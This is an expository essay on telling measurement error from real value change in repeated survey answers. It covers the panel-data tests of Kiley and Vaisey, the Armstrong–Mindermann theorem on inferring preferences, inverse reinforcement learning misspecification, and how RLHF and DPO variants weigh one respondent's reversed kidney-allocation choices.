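Suppose nobody's values changed, half the people favour counting waiting time, half oppose it, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance of making exactly one error in two interviews is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so 180 of the 1,000 people would switch answers. We would see the same results if nobody made an error and 180 people changed their minds, or with many mixtures of error and change. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) conclude in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data* that researchers can never establish from two waves of interviews whether a changed answer is an error or a genuine shift.

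The explanations predict different results in a third wave. If the 180 people who switched changed their minds for good, all of them will repeat their new answer. If people keep changing their minds at the same rate, about 148 will repeat it. If the switches were errors, 90 will.

### The one-half rule

The figure of 90 does not depend on the error rate. Take someone whose fixed answer is yes and who gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, independently of the other times. She can switch between the first two waves in four ways:

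| Answers | Probability | At the third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | (1 − e) × e × e | Keeps the new answer |
| No, yes, yes | e × (1 − e) × (1 − e) | Keeps the new answer |
| Yes, no, yes | (1 − e) × e × (1 − e) | Goes back |
| No, yes, no | e × (1 − e) × e | Goes back |

The two rows in which she keeps the new answer add up to e(1 − e), and so do the two in which she goes back. Exactly half of all switchers should therefore keep their new answer, because a switcher's error is as likely to have come in the first wave as in the second. This holds for each person, whatever her error rate, so it also holds for a group that mixes careful and careless people.

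It does require each person's error rate to stay the same. Suppose people make errors 20% of the time in the first wave, because the survey is unfamiliar, and 10% after that. Then 26% switch answers between the first two waves, and 65% of those keep the new answer in the third wave, although nobody's values have changed.

### Baselines and updating

Kiley and Vaisey used the same idea to test their settled dispositions model, in which answers vary around a fixed baseline, against an active updating model. In the updating model, each answer is the previous answer plus the effect of anything new, so whatever moves a person's answer once becomes part of her starting point for the next time. To compare the models, they predict a person's third answer from her first two:

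E(y₃) = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are her answers, E(y₃) is the expected third answer, and α is a constant. The number β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is 0 if everyone answers at random and approaches 1 if answers hardly fluctuate. The number φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer rather than the first. It is 0.5 if people return to a baseline, because both earlier answers are then equally good clues to that baseline. It is close to 1 if changes last, because the first answer then adds nothing useful to the second.

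Suppose a man rates an act 2 on a seven-point scale and later rates it 6, the average rating is 4, and β is 0.8. The model predicts that his third rating will be 4 if φ is 0.5, 4.3 if φ is 0.6, and 5.6 if φ is 1. In the experiment with sacrificial dilemmas, ratings that moved one point tended to move back 0.4, which corresponds to a φ of a little over 0.6.

### One question about abortion

The General Social Survey, the source of Kiley and Vaisey's data, asked the same people three times over four years whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered every time, 257 switched between the first two waves. If nobody had changed their mind, about 129 of them should have kept the new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference as evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less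 than 1% of the sample.

This subtraction gives too low a figure, because the one-half rule applies only to people who did not really change. If 37 people changed for good, and half of the other 220 switchers kept their new answer by chance, the total who kept it is 37 + 110, or 147. So 37 is a better estimate than 18. The estimate rises to about 46 if people make errors 5% of the time, since some of those who changed will then misreport their new view. That is still only 2% of the sample, and it may be too high, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

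### Results across many questions

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of their 183 questions (about 40%), and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. On most questions, by their method of counting, fewer than 1% of people changed lastingly, and the figure never exceeded 5%. Even if these figures are doubled, for the reason just given, lasting change is still far less common than temporary change.

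They also combined related questions into scales, which raised β but left φ about the same. This is the expected result if averaging removes error without hiding lasting change. The amount of updating differed by age on 22 questions, and on most of those, people aged 30 or under updated more.

Gay rights were the marked exception, with all six questions on the subject showing updating. During the years the panels covered, 2006 to 2014, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some Republicans began to follow. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that the attention the issue received made people unusually open to revising their views.

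However, the highest φ came from a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first and second waves, and 0.57 in a panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. Someone whose values stayed the same could still have rated the two presidents differently.

### Which answer is the odd one out?

The one-half rule ignores people who gave the same answer twice and then switched. Kevin Kiley explains why they matter in his note *SEM measure of stability*. When someone answers a yes-or-no question three times inconsistently, one answer differs from the other two. If values are fixed and the error rate is constant, that answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. If people change their minds for good, it will usually come first or third, because a differing answer in the middle means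 that the person switched back.

The table shows how often each answer was the odd one out. The first row gives Kiley's figures, which differ slightly from those in the published article. The other two rows come from the full counts that Vaisey and Keskintürk report.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal abortion after rape | 149 | 111 | 128 |
| Legal abortion for any reason | 233 | 200 | 206 |
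| Legal marijuana | 180 | 146 | 207 |

Fixed values with random error could fairly easily produce differences of this size on the two abortion questions, but would do so only about one time in 200 on the marijuana question. Of the 207 people whose third answer on marijuana differed from their first two, 153 had moved towards legalisation and 54 away from it.

This result shows a weakness in the original test. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on marijuana, and attributed the growth in support mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. But the counts follow the same people, and support among them rose from 44% to 51% in four years. As Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, the constant α in the equation includes any shift that everyone shares, so φ can stay low while many people move in the same direction. Vaisey and Keskintürk simulated millions of surveys. In those that most resembled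 the real one, between two and four people in ten had moved towards legalisation, by roughly one standard deviation.

A later method uses all three answers. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the same questions separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every panel: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, and had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because people who buy a gun usually keep it. But splitting the data into separate panels made each sample smaller, so the method could easily miss a few people who changed their moral views.

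### Longer panels

Four years may be too short to observe changes that come with parenthood, illness or age. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 questions from six panels, some decades long, in five countries. It added a model in which each person's answers drift along their own straight line. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that this model fitted best for 297 of the questions, and the model of settled dispositions for 112. So longer panels show evidence of lasting change on most questions. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, that is about a seventh of a point per decade.

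These results conflict less than they seem to. A large enough sample, observed for long enough, will show some lasting change on almost any question, and a test for whether there is any change does not show how much. Edelmann and colleagues therefore measure its size. They divide the variation in answers into stable differences between people, straight-line change within people, and a remainder that fits neither. Their measure is

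ω = change within people / (change within people + stable differences between people)

If stable differences account for 62% of the variation, change for 6% and the remainder for 32%, then ω is 6/(62 + 6), or about 0.09. That is close to the median across 609 questions, which was 0.094; the highest value was 0.26. ω was often close to zero for questions about abortion and civil liberties. The remainder was typically between 22% and 37% of all variation, over four times as much as lasting change.

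A low ω is partly to be expected, because someone who joins a panel at 50 brings five decades of accumulated differences with her, and the panel then observes her for perhaps ten years. It does not show that her values barely changed before she joined. The measure also assumes that people change in a straight line, so a woman who adopts a new view for several years and then abandons it adds mostly to the remainder.

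The large remainder makes it easy to overestimate lasting change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood*, a study of four broad groups of personal values in Germany between 1999 and 2017, attributes about 45% of the variation to changes within people and concludes that values do not remain stable. That 45% includes errors and passing moods, so the roughly 5% accounted for by individual trends is the better guide to lasting change.

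### What a return to baseline leaves open

People who return to an earlier answer may have corrected an error, or they may have held a different view for a while. Repeated surveys can only show whether a change lasted longer than the gap between them. Suppose a woman gives waiting time more weight for six months after a friend joins the transplant list, then less again as the memory fades. If the surveys are two years apart, her changed answer can't be told apart from an error, but if they are two days apart, it would look like a lasting change.

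The one-half rule also doesn't require anyone to have a value. It holds for any fixed probability of saying yes, including 50%, so it applies to people who toss a coin, are torn, or answer from whatever comes to mind. A low β suggests that there are many such people, but a middling β and a φ of 0.5 would not settle the dispute between Converse and Achen.

The baseline may not have existed before the first interview. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw makes its colour more likely in future, so early draws have lasting effects. Yet the sequences have exactly the same probabilities as if each urn had started with its own fixed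 chance of producing red, anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The same could be true of the kidney survey. Suppose the woman starts with no preference, and each choice of a patient adds one memory in that patient's favour. The chance that she picks A, then B, then B is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, or 1/12, and so is the chance that she picks A, then B, then A. She therefore obeys the one-half rule even though her answers are creating her preference. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that if a model with fixed differences between people can generate a record of answers, so can some model in which past answers shape later ones, and vice versa.

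The order of people's answers is evidence against a fixed baseline, which might otherwise seem the simpler explanation. If each person's baseline were fixed, shuffling their answers should make no difference. Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this on attitudes in a long American panel and found that like answers followed one another more often than in any of 10,000 shuffled versions. This fits with Lersch's evidence of gradual change. But it is weak evidence that answers shape later answers, because the same kind of test also found a non-random order in data from a song-download experiment designed to rule out such influence.

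When a change lasts, we cannot tell from the answers whether the person made it for good reasons. Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new baseline as updating, whatever its cause. A woman who changed her mind after talking to patients and a woman who believed a lobbyist's lies would both switch answers and keep the new one.

Panel data are also a poor guide to which people changed. For the question about abortion for any reason, Vaisey and Keskintürk found that simulations in which 10% of people changed a lot fitted the data about as well as simulations in which everyone changed a little. Even when they knew the true rates in their simulated data, they identified only 21% of the people who had changed, while correctly classifying 83% of those who had not. A developer who wanted to follow lasting changes and ignore errors would therefore often misjudge individual people.

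### Data that would help

Repeating a question after gaps of different lengths would help to separate error from short-lived change. Suppose that a group's answers about the same pair of patients conflict 20% of the time within an hour, 30% after a week, and 30% after a year. Lapses could explain the first 20%. The extra 10 points after a week would suggest moods or views that last for days, and the lack of a rise after that would count against lasting moral change. If the figure after a year were 45%, the case for lasting change would be much stronger. The kidney surveys already repeat some pairs within and between sessions, but people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which would make the error rate look too low.

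Asking people how confident they are would help distinguish firm opinions from non-attitudes. If most reversals came from people who said they were guessing, it would seem less plausible that everyone has a stable value. Confidence is less useful for detecting people who form a preference as they answer, because they may feel sure each time.

Panel surveys usually repeat a question in the same words, so if a phrase always pushes someone towards yes, its effect becomes part of her baseline. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their estimate of a settled disposition includes any such bias. If people gave the same answers when the question was reworded and the options reordered, that would be evidence for a stable value, while answers that changed with the wording would support the view that people construct their preferences. Neither result would identify someone whose values leave the options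 unranked. The small-improvement test is more suitable for that.

People's reasons are the most direct evidence of whether a lasting change is a moral change. A woman who now chooses B might say that she distrusts the survival forecasts, that she has met people on dialysis, or that she read something about patients like A. Researchers could then check whether what she read was true. They should ask for her reasons each time she answers, before showing her any earlier answers, so that she does not just defend those.

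To find out whether answering creates the preference, researchers would have to influence the first answer. Gelastopoulos and colleagues recommend looking for a random shock and measuring its later effects. In the first session of a kidney survey, a randomly chosen half of the participants could see years of life listed first, and the other half waiting time. Everyone would see the same layout in later sessions. If the first group still chose A more often months later, an arbitrary feature of one session would have had a lasting effect on their choices. If the groups soon gave the same answers, that would count against the idea that the first answer had formed the preference, and would suggest that people were returning to something the survey did not create.

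## Whether choices alone can show what someone values

Suppose researchers ran enough experiments like these to predict which patient the woman in the kidney survey would choose from any pair, on any day and after any conversation. They would still have to work out what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply.

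### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, errors included. Together they produce her behaviour:

planner(reward) = behaviour

An observer sees only the woman's behaviour. A planner and a reward are compatible with that behaviour if together they would produce exactly what the observer saw. The first theorem is that every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. So nothing the woman does can rule out any reward. An AI system acting for her also has no safe option. By an earlier theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow, whatever the system does, she might have a reward under which its shortfall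 is at least half the largest possible.

A planner that ignores rewards seems contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs do very well by this standard:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: does whatever has the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else |
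| Fully anti-rational: does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

These pairs are simple because each can be built by slightly extending the shortest program that produces any compatible pair. A few extra lines make that program apply the planner to the reward and work out her behaviour. A few more define a reward that gives one point to whatever she does, or build a planner that always acts as she does. So none of the three pairs can be much more complicated than the simplest compatible pair.

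We can change the correct pair in a similar way. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing her actions, she still does exactly the same things, and the program is hardly any longer. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, but designing a language in which the correct pair might take a single character would require knowing the correct pair already. Counting the program's running time does not help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes these three pairs but lets in other absurd ones.

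Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A record of their behaviour already contains this effect, but the correct planner must also mark it as an error and give its exact size. The conjecture seems plausible, and if it is right, searching for the simplest pair would favour the wrong answers.

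### Monday and Thursday

The theorem is about a person's behaviour in every situation and not about two survey answers, but we can apply its idea to the woman's reversal. Treat Monday and Thursday as different situations, which the theory allows because a situation can include everything that happened before it. All of these pairs then make her choose A on Monday and B on Thursday:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
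|---|---|
| A on both days | Correctly on Monday, with a slip on Thursday |
| B on both days | With a slip on Monday, correctly on Thursday |
| A on Monday, B on Thursday | Always picks what she wants |
| B on Monday, A on Thursday | Always picks what she does not want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks A on Monday and B on Thursday regardless |

Most people would reject the fourth row at once, but that does not help them choose among the others. The first two rows are both ordinary explanations, but a hospital that wanted to follow her values would give the kidney to A under one and to B under the other.

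More answers do not necessarily help us tell errors from changes in what the woman wants. The element of chance in the Bradley–Terry formula can stand for errors or for passing influences on what she wants, and Rawat and Rust show that models of either kind can give the same probabilities. If she chooses A 70% of the time, we can't tell from her choices, however many she makes, whether the other 30% are errors.

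A lasting change of the kind the three-wave test detects could also be in her planner. For example, she might have started misreading the waiting-time column on Wednesday and never stopped.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2015 essay. He imagines someone with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, who must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because real researchers have much less to work with, but he thinks even this version remains wide open.

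His reason is that accurate prediction is the wrong goal. A model that predicted the woman perfectly would reproduce her mistakes. To do better than she does, an AI system needs an error model, which specifies the parts of her behaviour to discard. Researchers cannot choose an error model by how well it predicts her, because a model that treats nothing as an error could predict her perfectly.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where a wrong turn is clearly a mistake. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. People who disagree about which answer in the kidney survey was the mistake may be disagreeing about morality, so the survey may not be a narrow domain even though it has only two options.

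Asking the woman which answer was a mistake would not settle the question, because Christiano's table already includes everything she would say, and researchers would still have to decide which of her statements to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that some people change their minds about which choice is rational when they hear an argument. Her statements can still help, but researchers have to assume something about when they are reliable. For example, they could reasonably assume that people usually know when they have pressed the wrong button.

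### Assuming a model of human error

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such assumptions into the planner, which allows for false beliefs and temptation. They wanted to model people like the daily smoker who wants to quit, whose most frequent choice is a poor guide to what he values. In one version of the planner, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, she values them at $3.23 and $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she will switch to the $100 as the day approaches.

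In one example, a simulated agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, it takes a long detour that avoids passing the doughnut shop. A model that accounts for temptation gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. They present this as support for the model, but 27 out of 50 is about what coin tosses would give. They also recognise that the field needs a better standard than agreement with human observers.

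Other researchers have assumed different kinds of error. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people who plan only part of the way ahead and replan as they go, which lets a program infer a goal even from a failed attempt. A known bias can even make someone's values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two prizes she prefers, so her route does not reveal her preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the prize she prefers, which shows which one she values more.

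*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) found that, in some yes-or-no decisions, researchers can identify exactly how a person trades one kind of mistake against another, even if she does not decide optimally. Uncertain cases make this easier. But the method assumes that she has such a trade-off, which is one of the points in dispute about the kidney survey.

In the kidney survey, researchers could estimate how much the order of the list sways people and subtract that effect. To do the same for sympathy, they would first have to decide whether it is bias or understanding. They couldn't decide this from the woman's answers alone, because models built on either assumption would fit them equally well.

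### What a correct or slightly wrong model leaves open

Even someone who knows the planner cannot fully determine the reward from choices. Suppose a person gains 10 points for entering a room and loses 10 for leaving it. If she does not discount the future and always leaves in the end, these points cancel, so she behaves as she would without them. Researchers call this kind of change to the reward "potential shaping." *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both include theorems on this ambiguity. No amount of data from a single environment removes it. Analysts can get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward of a particular action in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a simple way to recover the reward under such a convention.

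This ambiguity matters little in the kidney survey. With a single choice between two patients, it adds the same number to both scores, which does not change which patient scores higher. Using the wrong planner is more dangerous.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions about the planner the standard methods can tolerate. A method that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates none. A method that assumes noisy choice, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, tolerates some. An analyst who is wrong only about the amount of noise will still rank every course of action correctly. To identify just the best course of action, the analyst only needs the person to take the best action more often than any other. So the formula would identify the patient the woman favours if she chose that patient more than half the time, but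 not if a bias led her to choose the wrong one most of the time.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that for all the standard methods, even a tiny mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

For example, suppose a person values each reward at 95% of what it would be worth one step earlier, but an analyst assumes 95.1%. The analyst could infer that the person gains 951 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, these cancel (951 − 951). At the person's real rate, they leave a gain of one point (951 − 950), so an AI system planning at that rate would have a reason to make a pointless visit to the room. Larger numbers in the same proportion would give it a stronger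 reason.

These are worst cases, and an analyst who preferred small rewards would never have inferred 951 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate show that the standard methods offer no guarantee, but not that they usually go badly wrong. They accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, if the limits do not exclude the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners caused large errors, but better planners reduced them.

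Temptation also makes it harder to infer what people value from their choices. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that when people discount the future as Evans and colleagues assumed, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to work out what would be best for them.

### Learning the errors from data

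If nobody knows how people err, a program could perhaps learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and some also chose partly at random. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned.

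Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the researchers know the reward on some tasks or that the agent is close to rational. The table shows the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum and averaged over all the agents.

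| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the agent is rational but noisy | 80% |
| Learn the errors, knowing some rewards | 90% |
| Learn the errors, assuming the agent is close to rational | 86% |
| Learn the errors with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the errors helped, but the neural network's planning was imperfect. When the agent was perfectly rational, an exact model of its planning led to 98% of the maximum reward, and the learned models led to about 87%.

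Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agents' moves on new grids, and the results, in an appendix table, support Christiano's argument. The network with neither extra assumption best predicted the perfectly rational agent's moves, at 72%, compared with 64% for the network that assumed the agent was close to rational. But the rewards the first network inferred were almost worthless. The exact model that led to 98% of the reward predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good.

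Shah and colleagues could score the methods only because they had programmed the rewards themselves, and nobody can look up a real person's reward. In the kidney survey, the closest substitute for a known reward is the easy pairs, on which people hardly ever changed their answers. Researchers could treat those answers as correct and learn how often people make errors, but they would then have to assume that people make the same kinds of errors on hard pairs, which is doubtful.

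People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best for her, but not how much better it is. If she instead chooses with some randomness, using reward estimates that approach the true rewards, the observer can also recover the size of each reward after fixing their total by convention.

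This would fit the kidney participants who came to rely on fewer features, if practice was teaching them what they cared about. But unlike a film-goer, who finds out whether she enjoyed the film, a survey participant never finds out whether she chose the right patient.

### Stating the assumptions openly

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Observation alone cannot justify these judgments, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from their theorem that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest that researchers identify them and build them into systems that learn values.

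The problem also arises with plausible planners, as one of their examples shows. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her choice is sensible under either reward, even though the two are exact opposites.

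Watching Alice in other games would help, and so would looking at how she thinks. If she was calculating odds from the cards, she probably wants the money. But a researcher looking at her brain would first need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and this takes interpretation too.

The example also shows that an observer has to infer Alice's beliefs as well as her desires. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its picture of the world. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity when an AI system tries to detect a user's hidden bias, because the bias affects how the user perceives the evidence.

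Shared assumptions may favour different explanations of the woman's reversal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* summarises two experiments on how people explain an agent's path. A model in which the agent's goal could change matched their judgments better than one with a fixed goal. People who reason this way might conclude that the woman changed her mind, whereas a survey researcher would probably suspect a slip.

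*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that every method of eliciting preferences relies on assumptions about what is worth caring about, and that researchers should state those assumptions. People can then challenge them, though stating them doesn't make them correct. A developer might state that list order never matters, that answers given in two seconds don't count, and that an answer the woman would take back is an error. Few people would reject the first two. The third requires the developer to explain why her later judgment has more authority than her earlier one, which is the problem Infante and colleagues raised about the inner rational agent.

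### Hidden values, or nothing to find

These results are compatible with there being a fact about what someone values, though people sometimes take them to show otherwise. A fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. For example, a definite number of birds landed on a certain rock on a certain day a thousand years ago, but nobody can now find out how many. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what an observer can work out, and their setup assumes from the start that the person has a reward function.

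A second group of arguments is about whether people always have a preference to find. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), preference data cannot reveal what people value in hard choices, such as between Lisbon and Barcelona, because there is no preference to reveal. The theorem does not support this claim, which depends on the arguments for incomplete preferences.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further by explaining choices without any underlying reward. It treats them as the result of completing patterns learned from memory and society, and claims to be simpler than theories that also need a reward for every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result weakens this appeal to simplicity, because the pair with an indifferent planner and no reward is always among the simplest, even for a chess program written to win. A good argument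 against rewards needs evidence about how people think, like the evidence that supports the constructed view.

Researchers often leave the question open. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes either that people have a hidden reward function or that it is reasonable to model them as if they do. The difference matters when a person's answers conflict. If the woman has a hidden reward function, a developer who decides between A and B can get it wrong, but if the function is only a convenient model, there may be no fact about her that would make either decision wrong.

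### Values as the best interpretation

Some philosophers deny that a person's values are hidden behind her behaviour in this way. On interpretation theories, she has a value if the best interpretation of her includes it. Donald Davidson held that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which he called the principle of charity. This principle immediately rules out the anti-rational planner. Davidson did not regard charity as a guess about a hidden reward that might prove false, because he thought that someone who made no sense by any standard would have no beliefs or desires at all.

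David Lewis asked in 1974 how the complete physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes and wants. He later argued that we should attribute reasonable basic desires where we can. For example, we should say that a man wants a long life, not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. This principle counts against saying that the woman wants A on Mondays and B on Thursdays, but not against saying that she thought about waiting lists on Wednesday and changed her mind.

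Daniel Dennett held that a person has a desire when attributing that desire to them picks out a real pattern in their behaviour and predicts what they do. In 1991 he accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person's behaviour and disagree about which parts of it were noise, with no deeper fact to settle the disagreement.

These philosophers would therefore treat a tie differently. Suppose "she wants A and slipped on Thursday" and "she wants B and slipped on Monday" make equally good sense of everything the woman would ever do. Dennett could say that there is no fact about which is right. Davidson compared some rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. That comparison would fit two sets of scores that differed by ten points throughout, but it doesn't fit these two interpretations, because they favour different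 patients. Lewis thought that if the known rules of interpretation allowed two perfect answers, we had not yet found all the rules. He could also look for a difference inside her head, since he counted every physical fact about a person as evidence.

Theories that rely only on behaviour face a serious objection. A machine that looked up every response in Christiano's table would behave exactly like the woman, but it is hard to believe that the machine would value anything. A man might also hide a desire so well that nothing he would ever do gave it away. Lewis can handle these cases better, because the machine differs internally from the woman, and the man from someone who lacks the desire.

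Charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter's own values. Someone who thinks extra years of life obviously matter most will find it charitable to treat B as the slip, while someone who thinks people should obviously wait their turn will find it charitable to treat A as the slip. But the interpretation must also fit the woman's other choices and her reasons. Almost any charitable interpreter would reach the same result on the easy pairs, but several interpretations may fit her equally well on the hard ones. A developer who records that she prefers A would then have to explain why that interpretation should count.

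## How AI training methods treat inconsistent answers

A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices has to handle reversals, even without knowing what caused them. Every training method has an assumption about reversals built into its formula, and a developer can adopt that assumption without noticing.

Suppose the woman in the kidney survey, who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday, also chose A on Tuesday. Without this third answer, several of the methods would give a tie.

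### Three answers, several scores

In standard RLHF, the developer fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The best-fitting probability of choosing A is two thirds, the share of times she chose it, which gives A a lead in score of 0.69. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself to make the answers people chose more likely. It uses the same formula, so A's lead is again 0.69. Both methods treat Thursday's answer as chance variation around fixed scores.

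Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance has also flipped a fixed share of the recorded answers, ε. They correct for this by changing the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit an answer and that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded answer) − ε × loss(opposite answer)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have calculated from unflipped answers. Suppose ε is 20%, the highest average rate at which participants in the larger kidney study departed from their usual answer. The correction raises the woman's probability of choosing A from 67% to (0.67 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 78%, and raises A's lead to 1.25. The method becomes more confident in A because it treats Thursday's answer as a probable error.

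*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) assumes that preferences drift. Its method multiplies an answer's weight by a discount, γ, for every step into the past. If each step is a day and the developer trains on Friday, a γ of 0.95 gives Thursday's answer a weight of 1, Tuesday's 0.90 and Monday's 0.86, and A's lead falls to 0.57. A γ of 0.7 gives weights of 1, 0.49 and 0.34, and B leads by 0.18. The researchers used both values in different tests, and the developer cannot tell from the woman's three answers which value suits her.

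Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute reversals to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answers but that the reward model does not receive. It could be who the rater is, what she thought the task was, or even the day of the week. Their method gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the range has an average μ and a spread σ:

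P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the fraction into a probability. The fraction must be 0.43 to give a probability of two thirds. If both patients' scores have a spread of 1, A leads by 0.61 on average. But spreads of 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B, with a lead of 0.56, fit her answers equally well. A cautious developer who ranks options by how badly they might score, for example by the lowest 1% of the range, would rank A first with the equal spreads but B first with the unequal ones.

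| Method | What it takes the reversal to be | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Chance variation around fixed scores | 0.69 | 67% |
| Noise-robust DPO, 20% flips | Probably a flipped answer | 1.25 | 78% |
| Recency weighting, γ = 0.95 | Drift | 0.57 | 64% |
| Recency weighting, γ = 0.7 | Drift | −0.18 | 45% |
| Distributional, equal spreads of 1 | The effect of hidden context | 0.61 (on a slightly different scale) | 67% |

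The last stage of training can magnify these differences. In theory, it multiplies the odds that a language model recommends A over B by exp(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Son and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their language model tests. At that setting, a lead of 0.69 multiplies the odds by 1,024, so a model that started out recommending the two patients equally often would recommend A 99.9% of the time. With the steeper discount on old answers, it would recommend B 86% of the time. Neither model would match the woman's own choices, since she chose B one time in three.

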